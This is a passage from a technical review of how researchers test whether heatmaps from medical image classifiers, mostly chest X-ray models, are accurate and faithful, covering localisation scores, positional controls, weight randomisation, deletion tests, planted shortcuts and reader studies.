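The least accurate network's heatmaps hit the polyp in 96% of images, while the most accurate network's did so in only 36%. The MAE network was almost as accurate as the best and its heatmaps also reached 96%, so higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make the heatmaps worse. But a developer can't infer the quality of the heatmaps from the accuracy of the diagnoses.

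The first two networks are 60 points apart in the pointing game but have nearly the same IoU. This may be because many of the second network's peaks fell just outside the polyp while the rest of the highlight covered it.

The 36% comes from only 50 images, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The 60-point gap is far too large to be chance, but many smaller differences in the study could be. Attention was best or tied for best in the pointing game for 12 of the 16 networks, Chefer's method had the best IoU for 13, and Grad-CAM generally did worst. Chung and colleagues therefore recommend attention for finding the single most important location and Chefer's method for other purposes.

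### How the size of the mark changes the score

A random point has a 60% chance of landing in a box that covers 60% of the image, so large boxes raise every method's score. On the oesophagus images, for example, the network trained from scratch detected only 61% of the diseased images in the validation set, yet its attention peaked inside the expert's box in 98% of the marked images. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes in this dataset and in the bone X-rays often include a lot of healthy tissue.

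Small marks can keep IoU low even when a heatmap peaks in the right place. On breast MRI, no network or method averaged an IoU above 0.08, although attention in the DINO network peaked inside the tumour box in 52% of images. The 5% cut-off may be part of the reason, because a rectangle around 5% of the pixels covers at least 5% of the image. If a tumour's box covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even with perfect placement.

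The choice of cut-off matters on chest films too. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) tested heatmaps against 984 boxes drawn by radiologists, from the public archive ChestX-ray14. With class activation mapping, an older method that Grad-CAM generalises, the usual cut-off gave boxes with a median area 5.9 times that of the radiologist's box. A box that large can't have an IoU above 0.17. Raising the cut-off reduced the median to 1.45 times the radiologist's area. The share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 then rose from 53% to 59%, while the share with at least 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. The heatmaps were the same throughout, so a published overlap score means little unless the cut-off and the size of the resulting boxes are also reported.

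Chung's team recommends replacing boxes with outlines. This would matter a great deal for pneumothorax, where the air often forms a thin curved band. A band of 1,000 pixels might need a box of 5,000, and a heatmap peak in the other 4,000 would count as a hit even though it fell on healthy lung. Outlines still leave some uncertainty. Qiu compared two groups of radiologists who had outlined the same findings under the same instructions, and one group's outlines typically had about two thirds the area of the other's.

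### What a map can score from position alone

Many diseases usually appear in the same place. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same part of a chest X-ray, so a heatmap that highlights the lower middle of every X-ray will score well for this condition even though it doesn't depend on the image.

Qiu measured this effect by comparing each heatmap's box with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centred in the image. The heatmap had to beat whichever of these controls did best for that finding. For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met the loosest criterion (at least a tenth of the box inside the doctor's mark) every time. Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM reliably beat the controls on only two to four of the seven other findings in ChestX-ray14.

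Failing the test would mean little if nobody could pass it, so Qiu also applied it to radiologists' outlines, using a second collection of films from Stanford. The outlines beat the controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, depending on the scoring rules. On the same collection, the heatmaps beat the controls on two or three.

Attention has a similar problem on CT scans. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (2026) tested whether attention can pick out the slices of a scan that show disease. A bell curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the images, reached an AUC of 0.78 on chest CT. None of the existing attention-based methods in the comparison exceeded 0.69. The study's own method beat the curve by at least 0.08, so the images did contain useful information that the older methods' attention did not reflect.

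Models that answer in text can also depend on typical positions. Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues found in *Beyond Diagnosis* that GPT-4, now an old model, located findings well when their anatomical position was fixed but struggled when it varied between patients.

### The Hyderabad audit of vision-language models

According to The New Indian Express, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had identified on thousands of public chest X-rays. MICCAI 2026, a leading conference on medical image computing, accepted the work. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap. MedGemma came second, according to a Russian press report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"),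 which also says the data came from three public collections and an extra sample of patients with pneumothorax.

According to the Russian report, the heatmaps from all four models were no more accurate on typical cases than simple templates made by averaging where each disease appears. On atypical cases, where the finding differed markedly from the average picture, only MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located it on the individual film. The overall ranking did not show either result.

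Removing diagnostic information also made localisation worse. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggests that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heatmap. That would fit the result on typical cases, since a model that has classified an image as pneumothorax could highlight the usual place for one without detecting any air there.

Two radiologists also judged the heatmaps, in a study of 124 cases, and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of the overlap ranking. The researchers think a broader heatmap may be more useful because a radiologist often examines the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent. IoU penalises that breadth, giving only 0.25 to a region that contains the whole mark but is four times as large. Two readers are too few to settle which kind of map doctors prefer, and *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning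 in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) criticises maps that cover much of the lung when the lesion is a small nodule.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, reached a less favourable result for MedGemma. On 637 films from another public collection, PadChest, its attention covered the radiologists' boxes slightly less well (0.037) than boxes the team shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052). The two results may be compatible, because a model can do well on the atypical films and still have a low average over all films. The score also depends on how the map is drawn. On Stanford films with outlines, the same MedGemma model scored 7% in the pointing game with raw attention and 0.3% with attention rollout.

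Grad-CAM maps from two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed the same test, so the test was not at fault. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) likewise found that the attention maps of several medical models matched expert marks poorly on medical images, but the same models did well on everyday photographs.

### Controls for a fair test

The most important control is an anatomical average. For pneumothorax, a developer would align a separate set of marked films, average the marks into a template, and score that template as if it were a heatmap. Another easy check is to shuffle the marks among the films. One of Sadanandan and Behzadan's classifiers scored 37.5% in the pointing game and still scored 25% after shuffling, so two thirds of its score did not depend on matching the map to the patient.

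The developer should then report atypical cases separately. Suppose the template hits 90% of typical films and 10% of atypical ones, while the heatmap hits 90% and 60%. If 80 of 100 films are typical, the overall scores are 74% and 84%, a difference of only 10 points, even though the gap on atypical films is 50 points. Atypical pneumothoraces matter clinically because many of the sickest patients are lying down. Air rises, so it usually collects at the top of the lung in an upright patient but can collect near the base in one lying down.

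The test should also include healthy films, even though doctors have marked nothing on them. Most displays rescale their colours, so the map of a healthy chest will usually still highlight something. The developer can count how often the peak falls inside the template's region. If it does so in 70% of healthy films and 70% of films with a pneumothorax, the highlight is not a response to the disease. Films of healthy lungs with a drain still in place are especially useful, because a highlight that follows the tube can't be a response to trapped air.

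Finally, heatmap scores should be compared with human scores. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 outlined findings from Stanford for which other radiologists had marked the most representative point. Those points fell inside the outline 89% of the time, which is a more realistic target than 100%. Grad-CAM reached 58% for a convolutional network and 38% for a vision transformer. Averages like these can hide complete failures on particular findings. On films from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's heatmap peak fell inside the outline for 96% of enlarged hearts, while the transformer's never did for a pneumothorax. The transformer's result may be partly due to the method, since Grad-CAM suits transformers poorly, as Chung's team also found.

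### What a high or low score supports

If a heatmap beats these controls, a developer can say that it tends to highlight the place where doctors see the disease on that film. This is useful for directing a radiologist's eye, but it does not establish that the classifier used what was there. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, uses the hit rate as a "fidelity score". The name is misleading because a hit rate measures agreement with the people who drew the marks.

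Qiu's study shows most clearly that image structure alone can produce a good score. One of its maps used no information from the classifier. It compared each patch of a film with the same position in 1,000 other films and highlighted whatever was unusual. Averaged over eight findings, 50% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the radiologist's box, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. Because this map ignores the classifier, it can't explain it, yet it scored about as well as two standard explanations. When Qiu combined it with the classifier's own map, overlap improved, but the combined map reflected less accurately what the classifier depended on.

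A highlight in the right part of the chest doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct either, so it should not reassure a doctor. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, which is cruder than measuring overlap with a doctor's mark, and tested whether this concentration separated correct positive results from false alarms. For the convolutional network, it did no better than chance at the training hospital (AUC 0.48), while the network's confidence did better (0.65). On films from two hospitals in Hanoi, concentration was somewhat informative (0.62), but confidence was still better (0.69). False alarms usually came with maps as anatomically plausible as those for correct results.

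Low scores are harder to interpret because they have several possible causes. The map may be unfaithful, or the cut-off may be wrong for the size of the lesion. The classifier may also have used legitimate evidence outside the marked region. For example, a large pneumothorax can push the heart towards the other side of the chest. If a network used this shift but the radiologist had outlined only the air, the heatmap would be counted as a miss.

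A faithful map of a classifier that relies on chest drains would also score badly, because much of the drain lies outside the pneumothorax. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. They rated 54% acceptable but gave 27% the lowest grade, mostly because the highlight fell on pacemaker leads and other hardware. Those low-graded maps may also have been faithful, if the system relied on the hardware. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head that put 35% of its attention on a single patch, and attributes this to the annotation in the corner of the film.

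Developers should therefore record what each miss falls on, as well as the number of misses. Randomly scattered misses suggest a poor map, while misses that repeatedly fall on tubes, wires or side markers give the developer a specific shortcut to test for.

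## Testing whether the prediction depends on the highlighted region

If a heatmap keeps highlighting tubes, the developer has reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires changing something and observing the effect. Researchers mainly do this by randomising the network's weights, deleting parts of the image in order of importance, planting a known cause in the training data, or disturbing the image slightly. Each test detects some bad maps but misses others.

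### Randomising the weights

A network's weights contain everything it learned in training, so a map that looks the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers cannot show what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) turned this idea into a standard test ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). The tester randomises the weights either all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer, and compares the new map with the original. A related test, which the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes, compares maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

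Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. *RoentMod* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, notes that maps can stay nearly identical after randomisation, which suggests they show features of the images, such as edges. Ribs, drains and the edge of a collapsed lung all have sharp outlines, so an edge detector would highlight them whatever the network had learned.

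For attention maps, randomising a single layer reveals more than randomising the whole network. Randomising only the final layer of the chest classifier makes its diagnoses worthless but leaves the last-layer attention map exactly the same. Reversing that layer's signs also leaves the map unchanged. A developer who randomised the whole network would see the map change and might conclude that it had passed the test.

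The result can also differ between networks. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to three chest X-ray networks. This method adds up gradients as an image changes from blank to complete. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was −0.164 for a Swin transformer, 0.263 for a ConvNeXt network and 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which the team counted as a marginal failure. A developer therefore has to test the exact network that the hospital will use.

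A saliency method may fail the randomization test because of the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. In the paper's modified test, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. Passing is weak evidence too, because a map of random noise, redrawn each time, would also change completely.

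### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion tests whether the patches that a map ranks highest matter most to the output:

1. Rank the patches from most to least important, according to the map.
2. Record the probability that the model gives the diagnosis on the intact film.
3. Replace the top-ranked patches, perhaps the first 5%, and record the probability again.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original patch is left.
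5. Compute the area under the resulting curve.

With K equal steps, and p_k as the probability after step k,

area = (1/K) × (p_0/2 + p_1 + … + p_(K−1) + p_K/2)

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the top-ranked patches first, so a large area is good.

Suppose the chest classifier relies on the drain, and the tester deletes a quarter of the film at a time:

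| Order of deletion | Intact | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain first | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Lung's edge first | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

A radiologist would prefer the map that ranks the lung's edge first, but here it does worse than a random order because the drain stays in the classifier's input until the third step.

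An area of 0.30 means little without the random row for comparison. When the order is random, deleting a quarter of the patches leaves the same kind of image as restoring three quarters, provided that the tester fills the gaps in the same way. The insertion and deletion areas are then equal on average, so insertion minus deletion should be about zero for a random map and positive for a useful one. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its score. It also optimises maps for the two curves, which makes a high score less informative. Earlier work had found that such scores can depend on the settings of the test, so the study evaluates the maps with two ways of altering the image.

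### Four ways of deleting a patch

A network cannot simply take an image with holes in it, so the tester has to decide what replaces a deleted patch. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen showed how much this choice matters in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, their September 2026 breast MRI study. They used 1,022 samples, each showing one breast, and a vision transformer that classified them as no lesion, benign or malignant. The test scores come from 116 of the samples.

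The team compared seven methods. Two were last-layer attention and attention rollout. Three others (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout) combine attention with gradients, and the remaining two were Grad-CAM and its variant HiResCAM. They replaced patches with black squares, white squares or the lowest intensity in the scan, or used attention masking, which stops the other patches from receiving any information from a deleted one. These are the deletion areas for the methods that draw a separate map for each diagnosis:

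| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 |

(The paper gives two different values for GMAR with attention masking.)

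With black squares, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order scored 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a random order scored 0.512. The maps and the network were the same, but a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two tests.

Poolpol and colleagues think the black squares made the images too unlike real scans. The black value lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The random score of 0.355 fits this explanation because it is close to one third, the average probability per class when a three-class model's output no longer depends on the scan. If any few black squares ruin the prediction, the order in which they are added hardly matters. The team considers attention masking the most principled of the four options, though it works only with transformers.

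The study concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. That is an overstatement for the top two methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which never differed by more than 0.01. There is much stronger evidence that the replacement affects whether a good method looks better than chance.

Last-layer attention scored 0.407 with attention masking, clearly better than random, and rollout scored 0.413. Neither map is tied to one diagnosis, so for a fairer comparison the team also averaged each of the other methods' maps across the three diagnoses. Those averaged maps scored between 0.403 and 0.475, which puts attention among the best. Averaging worsened Grad-CAM's score from 0.336 to 0.475, so part of its lead came from targeting a specific diagnosis, although averaging may also have blurred its maps. Attention did less well on the insertion test, where it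 scored 0.562 against 0.505 for a random order, with overlapping intervals.

The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, and it detected 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol's team rightly says that a map can be faithful to a poor model, but nobody knows whether the same methods would rank highest on a more accurate model.

### Why studies of the same maps disagree

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout on four transformers, using photographs of blood cells and breast ultrasound images. They concluded that Grad-CAM was consistently better. Their published scores are more mixed, since rollout had the better deletion score for two of the four networks on both datasets. Subtracting each deletion score from the matching insertion score gives:

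| Network | Blood cells, Grad-CAM | Blood cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DeiT | 0.22 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| DINO | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Swin | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Grad-CAM did well with DINO, but on blood cells with the standard ViT and with Swin it may have done worse than a random order, assuming both tests used the same filling. Testing a random order would have settled this, but Barekatain and Glocker did not include one.

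Chung and colleagues compared maps with experts' boxes and called Grad-CAM inadequate for vision transformers. That result is compatible with a good deletion score. If a network uses something outside the box, a map that highlights that area should pass a deletion test and fail a comparison with the box.

Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) used a different measure in *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*. They removed sets of features from 300 chest X-rays and measured the correlation between the importance a map gave to each set and the network's output without it. The average correlation was 0.16 for the gradient-and-relevance method from Chefer's team, 0.10 for attention rollout and 0.07 for LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the image. The best method reached 0.22 on healthy X-rays but 0.07 on COVID-19 X-rays.

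The figure for attention is even weaker than it looks. Komorowski and colleagues used absolute values, so a correlation of −0.2 counted as 0.2, because an attention map isn't specific to any diagnosis. If the signed correlations followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, the same as LIME's, their absolute values would average about 0.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Those are the published figures for attention, so the result is compatible with maps that had no relation to the output.

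The choice of replacement can also favour some methods over others. For example, a model's score could be three times the brightness of patch A plus the brightness of patch B, with A at 0.2 and B at 0.9. Painting a patch black lowers the score by 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so B looks more important. Darkening each patch by 0.1 instead lowers the score by 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so A looks more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. A fill of zeros favours methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by its value, while added noise favours methods that use the gradient alone.

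When Picard and colleagues ran tests on photographs, deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill used to replace hidden pixels. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this is only limited reassurance because 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. No existing fill both removed the information and kept the image realistic, and networks made confident predictions from images that contained only the fill. Picard and colleagues propose designing a fill for each network that sets its last internal features to zero.

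When networks are compared, their original confidence also affects the scores. A network that gives the intact image a probability of 0.60 has less probability to lose than one that gives 0.95, so it tends to get a lower deletion area whatever the quality of its maps. Testers can correct for this in different ways, and *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows that the choice can reverse the conclusion. The study tested photograph classifiers with most of their weights removed. One way of retraining them increased the maps' insertion advantage over random maps by 0.03 to 0.05, but dividing the insertion score by the network's original confidence instead made the maps look worse than those of the full network.

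*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found that existing measures can fail to detect when a map is random, and introduced SaCo, a measure that can detect this. SaCo compares groups of pixels and checks whether the groups assigned higher importance affect the prediction more. On this measure, attention-based methods were generally more faithful than others, and adding gradients and combining layers improved them.

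### Planting a known cause

In a deletion test, researchers don't know what the correct map would look like. They can get a better idea by adding a mark to the training images of one class and confirming that the network has learned to rely on it. They can then check whether the map highlights the mark.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, did this with chest X-rays used to diagnose an enlarged heart. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to between 0% and 100% of the positive training X-rays. They then measured the share of the mark's pixels that fell within the top 10% of each map, using only X-rays on which the mark had reversed the prediction.

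SHAP, which estimates how much each region contributes to the score, detected tags very well but had difficulty detecting the lines. Attri-Net, a network that builds its own maps and bases its diagnosis on them, gave the most balanced results. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation highlighted the mark about equally whether or not the network relied on it.

The 10% limit stops a map from succeeding by highlighting everything. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* shows why such a limit is necessary. It tested 11 existing methods and found none consistently faithful. One covered at least 99.9% of the relevant area, but only 8% to 39% of what it highlighted was relevant.

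A map can also raise a false alarm. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands and compared a network that relied on the tag with one that did not. They measured how closely each map resembled a picture of the tag alone, where 1 means identical:

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
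|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The right-hand column should be close to zero. Guided backpropagation found the tag best but also produced the worst false alarms. On knee X-rays, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.49 and 0.48, so its maps hardly distinguished the two networks.

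Subtle causes are harder to find. None of the gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. They also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers using explanations. Participants who weren't warned about a possible shortcut did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method.

Whether researchers find an altered feature also depends on how they search for it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) changed the brightness of films with enlarged hearts. Comparing the films clearly revealed the altered ones, but a search for unusual concepts inside the network missed them. A tag added to films with one diagnosis can also appear in the network's explanation of another. *Attri-Net* (2024) added the text "CXR-ROOM1" only to films with enlarged hearts. The text also appeared faintly in the network's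 general explanation of fluid in the lungs, probably because the two conditions often occur together.

An unexpected highlight can be accurate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, places a white square in one corner of every training photograph of a car. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the square in every marked test image, but it fell in the same corner in 92% of unmarked ones. This could be a fault in Grad-CAM, or the network may have learned that an empty corner means "not a car". Similarly, a faithful map for an untreated patient might highlight the place where a drain would normally be.

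Benchmarks with an exact answer have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) added artificial lesions, either round or irregular, to brain scans of healthy adults, so the researchers knew which pixels determined the label. But as *EXACT* (2024) explains, a network may use the surrounding tissue to estimate what the lesion would look like without the brain behind it. Its output then depends on pixels outside the lesion, yet the benchmark counts highlights there as mistakes. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this benchmark in its work on suppressing false highlights. Removing highlights outside the lesion makes sense for a doctor who wants to see the lesion, but an auditor needs them to see what the output depends on.

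### Editing real images

Planting a mark requires training a new network, but researchers can test an existing one by editing the images. *RoentMod* uses a generative model to add a disease to a real, healthy chest X-ray and measures how the classifier's scores change for every condition. If adding fluid around the lung raises the score for pneumothorax, the classifier may be confusing the two or using the fluid as a clue to pneumothorax. Before testing, the team discarded images that readers had judged unrealistic or that showed an unintended disease.

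*Auditing Sybil* (2026) combined such edits with attention maps to examine Sybil, a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. In one benign case, half the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes outside the body. The attention map had highlighted the electrodes, but it could not have shown on its own that they raised the risk. The edits showed this and measured the size of the effect.

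Both approaches work best for things that people can see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in ways that human experts cannot perceive. Even if a map highlights every planted tag, that is not evidence that it would reveal a shortcut that people cannot see.

### Small changes to the image

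A map that moves when the image barely changes is a poor basis for choosing where to take a biopsy. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on eight networks, using skin photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. In one experiment, they searched for changes of at most 2 of 255 brightness levels per pixel that would disrupt the map without altering the diagnosis.

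When AttnLRP was used to explain the standard vision transformer on the chest X-rays, the original and disturbed maps had a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. With LibraGrad, the similarity was only 0.27. These are worst cases, because the disturbance was designed to defeat each method.

They also degraded the skin photographs in three ordinary ways. Reducing the contrast left the vision transformer's accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.92 instead of 0.93. JPEG compression lowered it to 0.80 and speckle noise to 0.79, so some maps in those tests may have changed because the prediction had changed. The contrast test is therefore a better test of the maps themselves. In that test, AttnLRP did better on overall visual similarity (0.87 against 0.76), but LibraGrad did better on whether the highlights stayed in roughly the same place (0.88 against 0.80).

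A map that always highlights the centre of the film is perfectly stable, so stability doesn't establish faithfulness. An unstable map may still be right, because a small disturbance might make the network switch from one piece of evidence to another without changing its diagnosis. The developer can check by running a deletion test on both the original and the disturbed image. If each map passes on its own image, the network's evidence probably changed.

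### Maps of wrong predictions

Hospital staff may trust a prediction more when the map highlights something that looks abnormal. Zain and colleagues examined this risk on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. Even when the networks were right, at most about 15% of the map's total importance fell inside the boxes.

They then looked at false positives in which a network named the wrong finding. The maps put 9.8% more importance on regions that really were abnormal than the value they calculated for chance. So a map can highlight a real abnormality even when the network's label is wrong. For just over half of the findings that the Swin transformer missed, including every enlarged heart it missed, the map was still concentrated on the finding. The audit did not cover pneumothorax, because the team mapped only each film's top prediction, which excluded the condition.

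### Maps built from sparse features

Some newer work replaces raw pixels or attention weights with features that people might be able to name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found that ten such features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance. They used a language model to describe what the features represented.

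*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Sula, 2026) used sparse features to improve an existing map that combines attention and gradients. The method identifies which features are present in each patch and how strongly each one affects the diagnosis, then increases or reduces the patch's attention accordingly. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and everyday photographs, scores rose by 10.5% to 34.8% on SaCo, by 9.7% to 43.0% on the correlation measure that Komorowski's team used, and by 1.8% to 10.8% on a pixel-deletion test.

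The gains are consistent but relative. If a map started at a correlation of 0.16, the best value in the study by Komorowski's team, a 43% gain would bring it only to 0.23. Naming a feature also doesn't show how the prediction would change without it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which did not study medical images, found that importance scores for sparse features predicted the effect of adding a feature better than chance, but not the effect of removing one. A developer who had found a "tube" feature in the chest classifier would need to test both adding and removing it.

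### A minimum protocol

A developer who wants to claim that a map shows what the chest classifier depends on should do at least the following:

1. **Fix the details in advance.** Record the network version, the map method, the layer and the diagnosis it explains, and choose the replacements for deleted patches before seeing any scores.
2. **Randomise the weights.** Do this for the final layer alone and then for the whole network, and put an edge detector through the same test.
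3. **Run deletion and insertion.** Use at least two replacements, including attention masking if the network is a transformer. Report each score beside a random order on the same films, with confidence intervals, and separately for films with and without drains.
4. **Plant one obvious cause and one subtle one.** Confirm that the network relies on each, and make the same maps for a network that never learned them.
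5. **Test stability.** Use the compression and contrast settings that occur at the hospital, and compare only films whose prediction stayed the same.
6. **Edit the suspected shortcut.** Erase the drain from real films and compare the change in score with the effect of erasing other areas of the same size.

If there is time for only one of these tests, it should be the last one listed, because it examines the classifier directly and its result remains valid even if every map is wrong.

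Some results suggest that the test itself has gone wrong:

| Warning sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A random order scores about as well as every map | The replacement ruins the image, whichever patches it covers |
| A film with every patch deleted still gets a confident diagnosis | The network treats the replacement as evidence |
| Insertion scores lower than deletion with the same replacement | The map is worse than random, or the software has reversed its ranking |
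| The best method changes when the replacement does | Each replacement favours a different kind of map |
| One network's maps look better only until the scores are adjusted for confidence | The networks started from different probabilities on the intact films |
| The map finds a planted tag in a network that never learned it | The method responds to bright or sharp-edged objects |
| The edge detector passes | The test does not depend on what the network learned |

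## Testing whether clinicians decide better

A heatmap can pass every test of faithfulness and still not help a patient, because the doctor may ignore it, misread it or trust the model too much after seeing it. Researchers therefore run reader studies, in which doctors diagnose cases with and without a model's help, and the researchers check the diagnoses against the correct answers.

### How a reader study works

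A study of heatmaps for the chest classifier needs at least three conditions: the film alone, the film with the classifier's score, and the film with both the score and a heatmap. The difference between the last two is the effect of the heatmap. Comparing only the first and third would count the score's effect as part of the heatmap's.

If doctors read the same films in every condition, no condition has harder films than another, but the doctors may remember a film from an earlier round. Separate sets of films avoid this problem, though one set may be harder. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyses data from 227 radiologists and 324 patient cases. In these data, 159 radiologists read different cases with and without AI, and 68 read the same cases both ways.

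The films must include some on which the model is wrong. Otherwise the study cannot detect over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. (Under-reliance is rejecting right advice.) If a is the share of cases with right advice, then

overall accuracy = a × accuracy with right advice + (1 − a) × accuracy with wrong advice

The overall figure therefore changes with the model's quality even if the doctors behave the same way. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3 percentage points when the advice was right and fell by 7 when it was wrong, for an average gain of 1. These figures fit advice that was right 80% of the time, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1. If the advice had been right only 60% of the time, the same behaviour would have lowered accuracy by 1 point.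 A hospital whose images differ from those in a study can use the two separate figures but not the average.

The result also depends on the reference diagnoses. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) analysed the same participants, images and AI outputs against different reference standards and reached different conclusions. If the original label is wrong, a doctor who follows correct advice is counted as over-reliant. The study recommends splitting over-reliance into missed disease and false alarms, which for pneumothorax would separate untreated patients from those given a drain they don't need.

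### Liking, trust, reliance and accuracy

Liking is a doctor's opinion of a display, trust is an attitude towards the system, reliance is whether the doctor follows its advice, and accuracy is whether the final diagnosis is right. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, note that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. They interviewed eleven radiologists who use AI for chest X-rays every day. One called heatmaps and confidence levels the most useful information on the screen, and another reported trusting the system more when it showed a confidence level. Comments like these, and the two radiologists' ratings in the Hyderabad audit, are evidence only about liking and trust.

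Higher trust isn't always an improvement. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that a network had drawn on spinal MRI scans. When they also saw the network's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are good if the outlines were right, but the physicians might also have begun to overlook mistakes, and we can't determine which happened from ratings and times alone.

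### Marked regions and example cases

A 2022 experiment compared two kinds of explanation for suggested chest X-ray diagnoses. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight films with suggested diagnoses that supposedly came from an AI system. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. One group saw boxes around the important regions of each film, while the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from another patient.

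| Advice | Accuracy with marked regions | Accuracy with example cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

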